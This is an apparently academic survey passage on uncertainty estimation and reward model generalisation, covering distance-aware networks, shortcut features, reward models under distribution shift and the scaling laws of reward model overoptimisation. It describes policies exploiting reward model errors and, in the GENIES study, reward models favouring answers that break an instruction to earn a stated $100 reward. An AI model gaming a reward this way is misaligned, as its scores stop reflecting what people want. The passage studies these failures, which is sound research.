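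Keeping embeddings apart also isn't enough if the output layer doesn't use the distance between them. SNGP, the method in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), therefore combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian-process output layer. On a toy dataset, either change alone left the network confident in some regions far from the data. The paper also derives the prediction that is safest in the worst case. If an input has probability $q$ of belonging to the trained domain, the network should give its usual prediction weight $q$ and a uniform guess weight $1-q$. With ten classes, a usual confidence of 90% and $q=0.3$, confidence should fall to 34%. The formula doesn't specify how to estimate $q$ from distance.

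Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested whether these methods predict errors under gradual shifts in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. They corrupted CIFAR-10 images with increasing severity and varied the rain and the height of the sun in a driving simulator. The table gives the probability that a method assigned higher certainty to a randomly chosen correct prediction than to a randomly chosen error. Chance is 50%.

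| Source of the uncertainty estimate | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Simulated driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network's predicted probabilities | 78% | 85% |
| SNGP | 83% | 85% |
| Density of embeddings, with spectral normalisation | 67% | 47% |
| Density of embeddings, with reconstruction of the input | 79% | 74% |
| Ensemble of several networks | 85% | 86% |

Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only one of the single-network methods that consistently beats ordinary predicted probabilities, although the two were practically equal on simulated driving. Stronger distance constraints did not reliably improve the estimates. The researchers suspect this is because the constraints preserve Euclidean distance between pixels, which means little for images.

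### Confidence far from the data

A ReLU classifier can become more confident as an input moves away from the training data, because the network's linear pieces continue beyond that data. Hein and colleagues proved this using the fact that the network has finitely many pieces, each covering a convex region of the input space. Multiplying an input by a growing factor $t$ moves it outwards along a straight line, which cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it. The input must therefore reach a final region and stay there.

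In that region, the score of each class $k$ has the form $s_k t + c_k$. The class with the largest slope $s_k$ eventually has the highest score, and its lead grows without limit. For example, if two classes have scores $3t$ and $t+4$, they tie at $t=2$, but the first has 98% confidence at $t=4$ and 99.97% at $t=6$. The proof requires only that the classes have different slopes, which is almost always true. But in a network built from kernels such as $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, every score falls to zero and the classes become equally likely.

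Hein and colleagues measured how much random noise images had to be scaled up before classifiers were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, so the result is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that predictions on real but unfamiliar images tend towards the best constant guess. That tendency can be weak, though, since the CIFAR-10 classifier was still 80% confident on images of house numbers, compared with 10% per class for a uniform guess.

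To address this, Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to assign equal probability to every class when shown noise images, including the most misleading variations they could find of each image. This did not reduce accuracy on familiar images.

| Average confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier | Ordinary training | With the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
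| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, other classes) | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial examples | 100% | 63.3% |

The repair worked well on images unlike any photograph in the training set, but made no difference on unfamiliar images with a similar structure. The theorem also still applied. The repair raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, but such a factor still existed. Ziomek and colleagues showed that layer normalisation removes the growth, but bounded scores can still be far enough apart to give high confidence.

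### Unequal and circular dimensions

A single large coordinate can dominate cosine similarity. The embeddings $(50,1,0)$ and $(50,0,1)$ have a cosine distance of 0.0004, because both point almost along the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves them at right angles, with a distance of 1. If the first coordinate is nearly the same for every input, it carries almost no information but makes all inputs look alike.

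Subtracting the average embedding removes a constant offset shared by all embeddings. A coordinate that is large and variable also needs rescaling, which Mahalanobis distance does. However, rescaling gives a coordinate that is mostly noise the same weight as an informative one.

Circular features cause another kind of error. The times 23:00 and 01:00 are two hours apart on a clock but 22 hours apart on a scale from 0 to 24. If a network learned a response for 23:00 that fades with clock distance, the response would look wrong on the scale because it would weaken from hour 23 down to hour 11, then strengthen again towards hour 0. Hue is also circular, which explains why violet resembles red.

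A network can represent a cyclic feature, such as time of day, as a circle. Straight-line distance then ranks pairs of times correctly by how far apart they are, but it compresses the long distances. On a circle of radius 1, points a quarter-turn apart are at a straight-line distance of 1.41, while points a half-turn apart, twice as far along the circle, are at a distance of 2. A generalisation curve that decays exactly exponentially with distance along the circle therefore does not decay exactly exponentially with straight-line distance.

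Training can produce the circular structure. In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) trained a ReLU network with ten hidden units on 50 points around a circle to judge which of several points was closest to a given point. The similarity it learned fell roughly linearly with distance around the circle until it reached zero, then stayed there.

### Limited resolution

The network's *resolution* is the distance at which this similarity reaches zero. Beyond it, the network cannot distinguish a far point from a farther one. Nurisso and colleagues show that this limit creates a trade-off between generalising and distinguishing items.

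Suppose a network treats two items as similar if they lie within its resolution and as completely dissimilar otherwise. Let $b$ be the share of the space within that distance of a typical point. In a generalisation test, the network has to choose which of two items is closer to a third, the probe. If exactly one item is within range of the probe, which happens with probability $2b(1-b)$, the network chooses correctly. Otherwise it has to guess, so its accuracy is

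$$p_S=\tfrac12+b(1-b)$$

In an identification test, the probe is identical to one of the items. The network guesses only if the other item is also within range, so $p_I=1-b/2$.

| Share of the space within range | Generalisation | Identification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59% | 95% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 59% | 55% |

Generalisation is best when the range covers half the space, but the network then fails a quarter of the identification tests. With ten items instead of two, identification accuracy falls to 20%. Generalisation accuracy is lower still if some parts of the space are more crowded than others. The trade-off depends on the cut-off. If similarity kept falling exponentially without one, a steeper curve would improve both kinds of accuracy.

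The small network's resolution also changed during training. Identification and generalisation accuracy both rose at first. The range of similarity then shrank, which improved identification but worsened generalisation. A length scale measured halfway through training would have been too long by the end. Developers can recompute distances after training to keep them current, but then they cannot use them to predict how training will change the space.

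Nurisso and colleagues looked for the same limit in larger systems. When they fine-tuned an image network on bird species, giving more weight to judgements of evolutionary similarity improved those judgements but made the network worse at identifying species. They also asked three small open language models which of two people was born closer to a given year. Accuracy fell as the given year got further from both birth years, which suggested a resolution of about 70 to 80 years. This evidence is weaker because distant comparisons may be harder anyway. If the people were born 40 years apart and the given year is 300 years from the midpoint, the model has to compare distances of 280 and 320 years. A model whose errors grow in proportion to distance would become less accurate even without a cut-off.

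### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature predicts the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. In CoinRun, reaching the end of the level is a shortcut for reaching the coin. Postels and colleagues connect shortcuts with feature collapse because a network that can rely on a shortcut may discard other information and then fail to detect changes in it.

A linear model shows how training can favour the shortcut. Suppose the coin produces a signal of strength 1, the end of the level produces a signal of strength 3, and the two always appear together. The model's output is $w_1+3w_2$, and the target is 1. Many pairs of weights fit perfectly, but gradient descent from zero changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal, so it reaches $w_1=0.1$ and $w_2=0.3$. The end of the level supplies 90% of the output. Removing the coin lowers the output by only 10%,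 and the distance between the inputs with and without the coin would be small if it were based on the model's weighted features.

Distance-preserving layers would keep the coin in the embedding, but they would also keep the background, which can hurt performance. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* found that networks trained on ordinary handwritten digits did worse on coloured digits when their architecture forced them to encode colour.

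Developers can fix this more directly by separating the two features in the training data. If the linear model also had to output 1 for the coin alone and 0 for the end of the level alone, the only solution would be $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$. But developers can do this only for shortcuts they have thought of.

### Embedding loss in reward models

Many reward models compute an embedding of the prompt and response, then convert it into a score with a small final layer. Two responses with the same embedding must therefore get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, calculate how much this limits the reward model.

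Let $\bar p$ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to another. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that look the same to the embedding, and let $\hat p$ be the reward model's own prediction. The reward model's average loss exceeds the best possible loss by exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,\hat p)\big]$$

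where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. The first term is the *embedding loss*, which results from merging responses that people distinguish. For example, suppose 90% of annotators prefer an answer with the correct dose of a medicine to one with the wrong dose. If the embedding merges the two answers, the reward model has to predict 50%, which costs 0.37 on that pair. Retraining the final layer cannot reduce this loss.

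The second term is the *agreement cost*. Even with a perfect embedding, a reward model that gives each response a single score cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match each preference, the preferred response must score 0.69 points higher than the other, but the three score differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The reward model does best by giving all three responses the same score, which leaves an agreement cost of 0.057 per comparison.

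Dong and colleagues measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on synthetic preferences and on real preferences about jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers. As the embedding gained dimensions, the loss fell and the cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They conclude that the embedding with the most dimensions may not be the best.

However, a richer embedding that contains everything in the simpler one cannot raise the best achievable total, because a sufficiently flexible final layer can ignore the additional detail. In the cycle above, an embedding that merges A and C gives the same total of 0.057, all of it now embedding loss. Any rise must therefore come from how researchers fit the scores, for example from constraints on the scores or incomplete training.

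Training the embedding and the final layer together does not guarantee a good balance either. Dong and colleagues analyse a process in which each round of training makes high-scoring responses more common in the data. The process can settle only when all remaining responses have the same score, so the reward model no longer ranks them.

### Predicting generalisation from geometry

*Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2024; published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026) presents a theory that predicts generalisation from the shape of the whole representation instead of from a distance law. Its stimuli vary in a few underlying variables, such as an object's shape and size, and each task divides the possible values of these variables into two classes. A simple readout learns the task from examples by comparing the average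 activity for each class.

Under certain conditions, four properties of the representation determine the readout's average error on new stimuli, and raising any of them while holding the others fixed reduces it:

- *Neural-latent correlation* measures how strongly activity responds to the underlying variables.
- *Neural dimension* measures how many directions the activity effectively spans. If the variances along the main directions are $\lambda_i$, it is $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$. Three equal variances give a dimension of 3, but variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only 1.4.
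- *Signal-signal factorisation* measures how well the representation keeps different variables in separate directions, with equal variance in each.
- *Signal-noise factorisation* measures how well it keeps noise out of those directions.

Enough examples will eliminate the error due to low correlation or low dimension, but not the error due to poor factorisation. For instance, if a representation encodes the position of the coin and the end of the level along the same direction, the resulting error remains however many examples the readout is trained on.

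The theory's predictions closely matched the measured error in simulations, even with few examples. They also matched it in networks with random and trained weights, and in recordings from two visual areas of macaque brains. John (2026) reports in *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* that the published study also includes recordings from rats during learning.

The best representational geometry compresses the less informative variables when examples are scarce and expands them as examples accumulate. Using a fixed length scale for every direction, or rescaling all coordinates equally from the start, would therefore be wrong for most of training. John also notes that two very different representations can generalise equally well for different reasons, so the four properties can be used to distinguish representations with the same accuracy.

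The theory is not yet a law of generalisation under distribution shift. Its tests used new tasks and new stimuli from the same distribution, so they did not measure generalisation far from the data. Researchers also need to know the underlying variables to calculate most of the properties. For a reward model, they would first have to decide which features of a response matter, such as correctness and length. Even then, the theory would predict how accurately a readout can learn a preference from those features, but not which of several equally successful preferences training will produce.

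## Reward models on unfamiliar prompts and responses

A reward model's training teaches it about differences between responses, so its errors on a new pair depend on how well the training comparisons cover the difference between those two responses. This dependence has an exact form when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features:

$$r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$$

The features $\phi$ usually come from a pretrained language model without its last layer. Preference training then only has to find the weights $\theta$.

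### An error bound for a linear reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a limit on the error in the learned weights. For each training pair, let $z$ be the features of one response minus those of the other. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over all $n$ training pairs, and it records how much the compared responses differed along each feature. If $\hat\theta$ are the learned weights and $\theta^*$ the true ones, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

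$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\le E,\qquad E=C\sqrt{\frac{k+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of features, $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ depends on the range of possible scores. The full version adds a small term for data that don't cover every direction.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a limit for a new pair. The error in the predicted score difference is at most

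$$E\,\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$$

The square root is a distance much like Mahalanobis distance, but it applies to the difference between two responses instead of to one response.

Suppose the two features are length and honesty, and $\Sigma$ is $\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ because the training pairs differed a lot in length but little in honesty. A new pair that differs only by one unit of length is at distance 0.1, while a pair that differs only by one unit of honesty is at distance 1, so its uncertainty is ten times larger. If $E$ is 1 and the true weight on both features is 0.5, the learned weight on length lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but the weight on honesty could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, so the reward model might score dishonest answers higher. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it would take 100 times as many comparisons of the same kind to make honesty as certain as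 length is now. Zhu and colleagues suggest finding pairs at a large distance and asking people to judge those instead, which takes fewer comparisons.

Two responses can both be unlike the training data and still be easy to compare. For example, two essays on an unfamiliar topic might differ only in length, in which case their shared features cancel out of $z$.

The bound also differs from a similarity-decay law because doubling $z$ doubles both the possible error and the true score difference. Along any one direction, a linear reward model therefore ranks pairs correctly at every distance or wrongly at every distance, and its confidence rises with distance in both cases. The ranking's reliability depends on whether the training data cover the direction and how large the uncertainty is compared with the predicted score difference.

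The bound is more useful for comparing directions than for its absolute size. If scores can range from −5 to 5, $\gamma$ alone makes the bound about 150 times larger. The proof also assumes that the true reward is linear in the chosen features. If the embedding gives an honest and a dishonest answer the same features, $z$ and the bound are both zero, even though the reward model must give both answers the same score.

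### Distance along a chain of comparisons

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) defines distance using a graph rather than a feature space. The points in the graph are the possible responses to a single prompt. Two responses are linked if a judge has compared them, or if the pretrained model already relates their rewards, for example because they mean similar things. Knowing the reward of one linked response still leaves some uncertainty about the reward of the other. The "inference distance" between two responses is the variance that remains along the best route between them.

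Suppose a link between similar responses adds a variance of 0.5 and a comparison adds 3. If response A resembles B, a judge has compared B with C, and C resembles D, then the distance from A to D is $0.5+3+0.5=4$. Another route with two comparisons and three similarity links would have a variance of 7.5, so it would not change the distance. A new comparison can bring two groups of responses closer together without changing their texts or embeddings.

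Uncertainty grows with this distance by definition, so the theory can be tested only if researchers can estimate the links without using the reward model's errors. Qiu and colleagues suggest that experiments could determine the graph's structure, and leave its connection with off-distribution situations to future work.

The researchers tested the theory's recommendation to compare responses that share their opening text when responses are very diverse and comparisons are scarce. They collected about 20,000 such comparisons and about 20,000 ordinary ones for each of three tasks: conversation, summarising dialogues and school mathematics. GPT-4 supplied the preferences and judged the resulting policies. Policies trained with reward models based on shared-opening comparisons won 65% of contests against those trained with reward models based on ordinary comparisons. This supports the recommendation,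 but the researchers did not measure whether errors grew with inference distance.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) comes closer to a test on real data. Its theory requires large score differences and good "connectivity", meaning that the training comparisons adequately cover those in the test set. The researchers trained a linear final layer on fixed embeddings from Llama 3.1 8B, using 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets, and tested all four versions on one of the datasets. Connectivity helped explain differences in accuracy that the score differences did not, but four training sets are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

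### Changing the size of the shift

LeVine and colleagues varied how the test data differed from the training data. They took a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the language model DeBERTa, and tested it on pairs of summaries, with the text to summarise as the prompt. In one experiment they translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time, and averaged the results across the three languages.

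They measured calibration as well as accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs for which it is 80% confident. To compute the calibration error, they sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The last column of the table gives the probability that the energy score ranked a random translated pair as less familiar than a random untranslated one, where chance is 50%.

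| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection by energy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63% |
| Summaries | 65.7% | 20.0% | 73% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77% |

Translating both the prompts and the summaries removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance, and most of the loss came from the summaries. This may be because, in the linear theory, a prompt change that shifts both responses' features equally cancels out of the comparison. The translation software may also have caused some of the loss by blurring real differences between the summaries.

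The energy score detected the more harmful shift more easily, but it would be an unreliable way to flag shifted pairs. Even with both prompts and summaries translated, a threshold that correctly identified 95% of one kind of pair would misclassify 60% of the other. With only the prompts or only the summaries translated, it would misclassify about 71%.

In the second experiment, LeVine and colleagues scrambled individual words, raising the probability of altering each word in steps, with ten random trials. Accuracy fell as they scrambled more words, again mainly because of changes to the summaries. Confidence at first fell more slowly than accuracy, so the model was overconfident at moderate levels of scrambling. At higher levels, confidence dropped quickly to match accuracy, and the model became better calibrated than on the original text.

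This pattern makes it harder to use confidence as a warning. A developer who tested the reward model only on the original text and on nonsense would find its calibration tolerable on the original and excellent on the nonsense, and would miss the overconfidence in between. The translated text fell in that middle region, with results similar to those for a scrambling probability of about 15%. LeVine and colleagues suggest that pretraining on many languages had already led the model to represent the translations fairly similarly to the English originals.

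Accuracy and confidence dropped surprisingly little even when the prompts were completely random. It seems the model could often pick the better summary without access to the source text, perhaps from fluency or length. High accuracy on unfamiliar prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model still compares a summary with its source.

The far end of these curves is hard to interpret because the original preference labels may no longer be correct there. If 30% of the pairs no longer had a better summary, a perfect judge would match the old label on only half of those, so its measured accuracy would be $0.7\times100\%+0.3\times50\%=85\%$ despite making no errors. If both summaries were random words, the right confidence would be 50% and nobody could achieve more than 50% accuracy, so good calibration there is not much of an achievement. The middle of the curve is more informative because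 most labels are still correct after light scrambling.

### Changing the kind of shift

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the kind of distribution shift may matter more than its size. The paper presents 69 shifts in eight categories. Each shift has a source dataset for training a reward model and a target dataset for testing it. In six categories the shift is simply large, such as a change of subject, difficulty or language. The other two contain targeted shifts, in which following the instruction conflicts with another feature that accompanied it in training.

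The researchers trained LLaMA-30B on the source data and compared its accuracy on the target data with the accuracy it could reach after training on the target data. The ratio of the first accuracy to the second, which they call *elicitation*, helps distinguish a model that lacks the skill from one that applies the wrong criterion. If a model can reach 100% with target training but gets 50% without it, it has the skill to rank the pairs, but training on the source data did not teach it to use that skill.

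Some very large shifts did little harm. After training on Python programming problems, the model ranked answers to questions about American history with 84% accuracy, which was 87% of what it could achieve. Training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones. Training on problems in normal Python gave 96% of the achievable accuracy on problems in an altered version of the language.

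Small changes to an instruction could cause much worse failures. Clymer and colleagues trained the reward model on general instructions and exam questions, then gave it instructions that prohibited a certain kind of answer but mentioned a $100 reward for giving it. The model preferred the answers that would earn the reward. It also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and it favoured common human misconceptions. By most measures of distance, a sentence about $100 changes a prompt less than switching from Python to history does, so a law based on overall distance would rank these failures in the wrong order.

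Lack of skill explains few of the differences in generalisation. With target training, the model could reach close to 100% accuracy on most shifts, and this accuracy had almost no correlation with how well it generalised. The language model's accuracy before reward training, when it chose the response to which it assigned the higher probability, was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.7 across shifts. The trained reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the target pairs, but with the correct labels on only 66%.

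One explanation, suggested by Clymer and colleagues, is that features common in pretraining data are easier for fine-tuning to pick up, so a reward model learns to favour a helpful or agreeable persona of the kind found in internet text. They regard their evidence for this as weak. They also tested another explanation, that the reward model learned to favour probable text because good answers in its training data were usually the more probable ones. If that were right, the model should have copied the mistakes of the rule "choose the more probable answer" more often after training on data where the rule worked well, but the correlation was only 0.2.

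Larger models generalised better on the large shifts but not, on average, on the targeted ones, and their mistakes overlapped more with those of the simple rule. A smaller model's accuracy also predicted a larger one's, without any measure of distance. Across the 69 shifts, the accuracy of LLaMA-13B correlated at 0.95 with that of LLaMA-30B, and even the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters correlated at 0.74. A developer could therefore use a small model to find shifts likely to cause trouble for a larger one, though the models tested differed in size by at most a factor of about ten.

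Other training methods helped only a little. Clymer and colleagues selected 15 shifts as a benchmark, and the method that did best on them searches for a direction in the model's embeddings that separates good responses from bad. It improved on the simple rule by 12% of the achievable accuracy, compared with 4% for standard fine-tuning and a rough ceiling of 48%. On six of the 15 shifts, it was close to chance or worse. Standard fine-tuning was more accurate within the original distribution, at 94% against 86%, so developers who chose between the two methods by their accuracy on familiar data would have chosen the one that generalised less well.

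### Explicit and implicit reward models

Developers can also obtain a reward model without training one separately. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, adjusts a policy straight from preference pairs, and the result implies a score for every response:

$$r_{\text{DPO}}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the policy before this training. The logarithm is a sum over the response's tokens (words or word fragments). With $\beta=0.03$, a 200-token response gets a score of 3 if training raised each token's log-probability by 0.5. The implicit score therefore depends on how much training changed each token's probability, while an explicit reward model computes its score from an embedding of the whole response.

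Lin, Seto and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). They trained three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on each of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit models were more accurate in 52% of the experiments on familiar data, practically a tie, and in more than 90% of those on the other datasets. The researchers measured a drop in the implicit models' accuracy of 3% on average and 7% at most.

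The datasets differed in several ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also tested two kinds of shift separately. To shift the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To shift the responses, they kept the prompts and had a different language model write new answers. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs, which avoided the stale labels of the scrambling experiment. The explicit model was more accurate under both shifts.

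The result matters for a similarity-decay law because the way the model computes its score must affect how much accuracy it loses. Both versions learned from the same pairs, and any distance between the datasets' texts is the same for both. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a follow-up, also measures generalisation by accuracy on unseen pairs, with half credit for ties. These accuracies show which version loses more, but they are not reported as a function of distance.

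### Current reward models

The reward models in the 2023 experiments are small or old by today's standards, but newer ones still lose accuracy when the task or the desired behaviour changes.

The largest measured losses come from the progress-scoring models of Shen and colleagues. They trained a separate version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on each of five kinds of task and tested every version on all five. The table gives each version's EPIC distance from the true rewards, where 0.71 means no correlation. Bold numbers are for the kind of task the version was trained on.

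| Trained on | Household | Science | Shopping | Blocks | Adventure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household chores | **0.21** | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Science experiments | 0.51 | **0.31** | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Online shopping | 0.71 | 0.62 | **0.24** | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Block-stacking | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.60 | **0.47** | 0.56 |
| Text adventures | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.60 | **0.20** |
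| No training: assume steady progress | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Shen and colleagues report that error rose by an average of 138% on unseen tasks. Averaging the table's errors before calculating the increase gives a smaller rise, from 0.29 to 0.60, or 109%. In 16 of the 20 pairings of a training task with a different test task, the trained model did worse than a rule that assumes steady progress whatever the agent does. The scores of the model trained on shopping were unrelated to progress on three of the four other tasks.

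The researchers blame surface patterns specific to each task. Their alternative uses a language model to describe the situation as a list of objects and attributes, such as a mug and its location, and scores how similar the situation is to the goal. Without any training on these tasks, it had an average error of 0.297, close to the 0.282 of a reward model trained on all five. The language model was much larger than the trained reward models, so the gain does not come from the representation alone. However, when the same language model judged the situation directly, without the list, the error was 0.322, which suggests that the list helped.

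*Position* (2026) found a similar reliance on surface signs in reward models for robots. Three of them ranked 72–77% of pairs correctly on simple tasks such as picking up an object and putting it down. But they gave too much weight to visible progress, which had accompanied success in training, and penalised bad behaviour too little. A robot that completes a task in an unacceptable way might therefore still score highly. The paper recommends including examples of failure in the training data to separate progress from acceptable behaviour.

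Preferences can also shift while the text still looks ordinary. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to different style preferences when the competing responses are equally correct. The best of 24 current models ranked 70% of pairs correctly and picked the right response from a larger set 49% of the time. Accuracy was lowest on reasoning problems, where the best conventional reward model ranked 66% of pairs correctly. The paper attributes this to mathematical and coding answers leaving little room for differences in style, which makes the responses in a pair very similar. If so, these errors occur because the two responses are close to each other, which is separate from how far they are from the training data.

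Some researchers now train a strong reward model on labels from a weaker one, because people may be able to supervise only part of what advanced systems do. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) argues that developers should test such models on preference datasets not used in training. A held-out test from the original dataset can show only that the model learned that dataset's preferences, which may include quirks of its prompts and labelling.

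### Curves and single drops

Of these experiments, only the scrambling test by LeVine and colleagues produced something like a generalisation gradient, because only they increased one shift in many small steps. Accuracy declined throughout, which is consistent with a smooth law. But they tested one reward model on one task, and they did not fit a formula that would distinguish an exponential from any other falling curve. The curve also does not give a length scale for real shifts. The researchers matched translation to a scrambling probability of 15% by comparing the results, so they inferred the distance from the same errors it is supposed to predict.

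The other studies compare familiar data with one or more unfamiliar datasets, and most do not measure how far apart the datasets are. GENIES has 69 shifts, which is enough to plot a curve, but the contrast between programming and the $100 offer suggests that the points would scatter widely around it.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found the opposite of what a similarity-decay law would predict. It used DPO to train several policies with different values of $\beta$, where a higher value keeps a policy closer to its starting point. For each policy's responses, it measured the cosine distance from the average embedding of a reward model's training data, and how much an ensemble of reward models disagreed about the scores. As $\beta$ rose, the responses moved steadily closer to the training data, but the disagreement steadily increased.

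Disagreement is not the same as error, and distance from an average embedding is a crude measure. The paper's explanation is that the responses became less varied and fell in a narrow region where the ensemble disagreed. This is compatible with the linear theory, because responses can lie near the centre of the data and still differ from one another in directions the data covers poorly.

A more direct test would use a linear final layer on fixed embeddings. Researchers could compute $\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$ for each new pair, divide it by the predicted score difference, and check whether accuracy falls as this ratio rises. They would need to fix the calculation before seeing the labels and collect new human judgements for the shifted pairs. Pairs like those with the $100 offer would be the hardest, because the distance would have to increase more for a one-sentence change than for a new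 subject.

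## Optimising a policy against a reward model

In the tests on unfamiliar prompts and responses, researchers chose the test pairs without looking at the reward model's scores. But policy training favours responses that score highly, whether because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. Errors that cancel out over a random test set may therefore not cancel out over a trained policy's responses.

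### Picking the highest score

Suppose the quality of possible responses to a prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a reward model's score is the quality plus a random error with mean 0. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 99% of responses. The other 1% are unlike anything in the training data, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3. On random pairs, this reward model is 84.8% accurate, compared with 85.2% if all its errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, so the unusual responses would barely affect its accuracy on an ordinary test.

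The table shows what happens on average when a developer generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Candidates | Score of the chosen response | Its true quality | True quality if all errors were small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

Among 10,000 candidates, 100 are unfamiliar, and the reward model overrates one of them so much that it outscores every familiar response. As the number of candidates grows, the selected response's score keeps rising while its quality falls, even though the reward model does not change. A generalisation gradient measured on random pairs would not show this.

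Stronger selection does not always do harm. In a related case, *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) used a learned simulator to choose between control policies. Choosing from 32 candidates instead of 8 raised the regret (the shortfall from the best available choice) from 0.047 to 0.083 on a walking task, but lowered it from 0.0011 to 0.0001 on a running task.

### The rise and fall of true reward

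Overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation raises a reward model's score but lowers the true reward. Measuring it takes far more human judgements than researchers can afford, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

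They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. For both, they measured the distance travelled as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ this distance follows from $n$ alone. If a share $u$ of the starting policy's responses score below a given response, best-of-$n$ makes that response $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses gives

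$$\text{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Two formulas fitted the gold scores, which start at zero:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the gain from optimisation and $\beta$ how strongly it backfires. The researchers fitted them separately for each method. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, best-of-$n$ sampling gives these results:

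| $d$ | KL divergence | Samples needed | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The true reward peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and falls back to its starting value by $d=\alpha/\beta$. A developer who watched only the proxy score would miss the peak, because that score kept rising in the experiments.

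Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 6, and its predictions then held up to $n=60{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 10. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinite slope.

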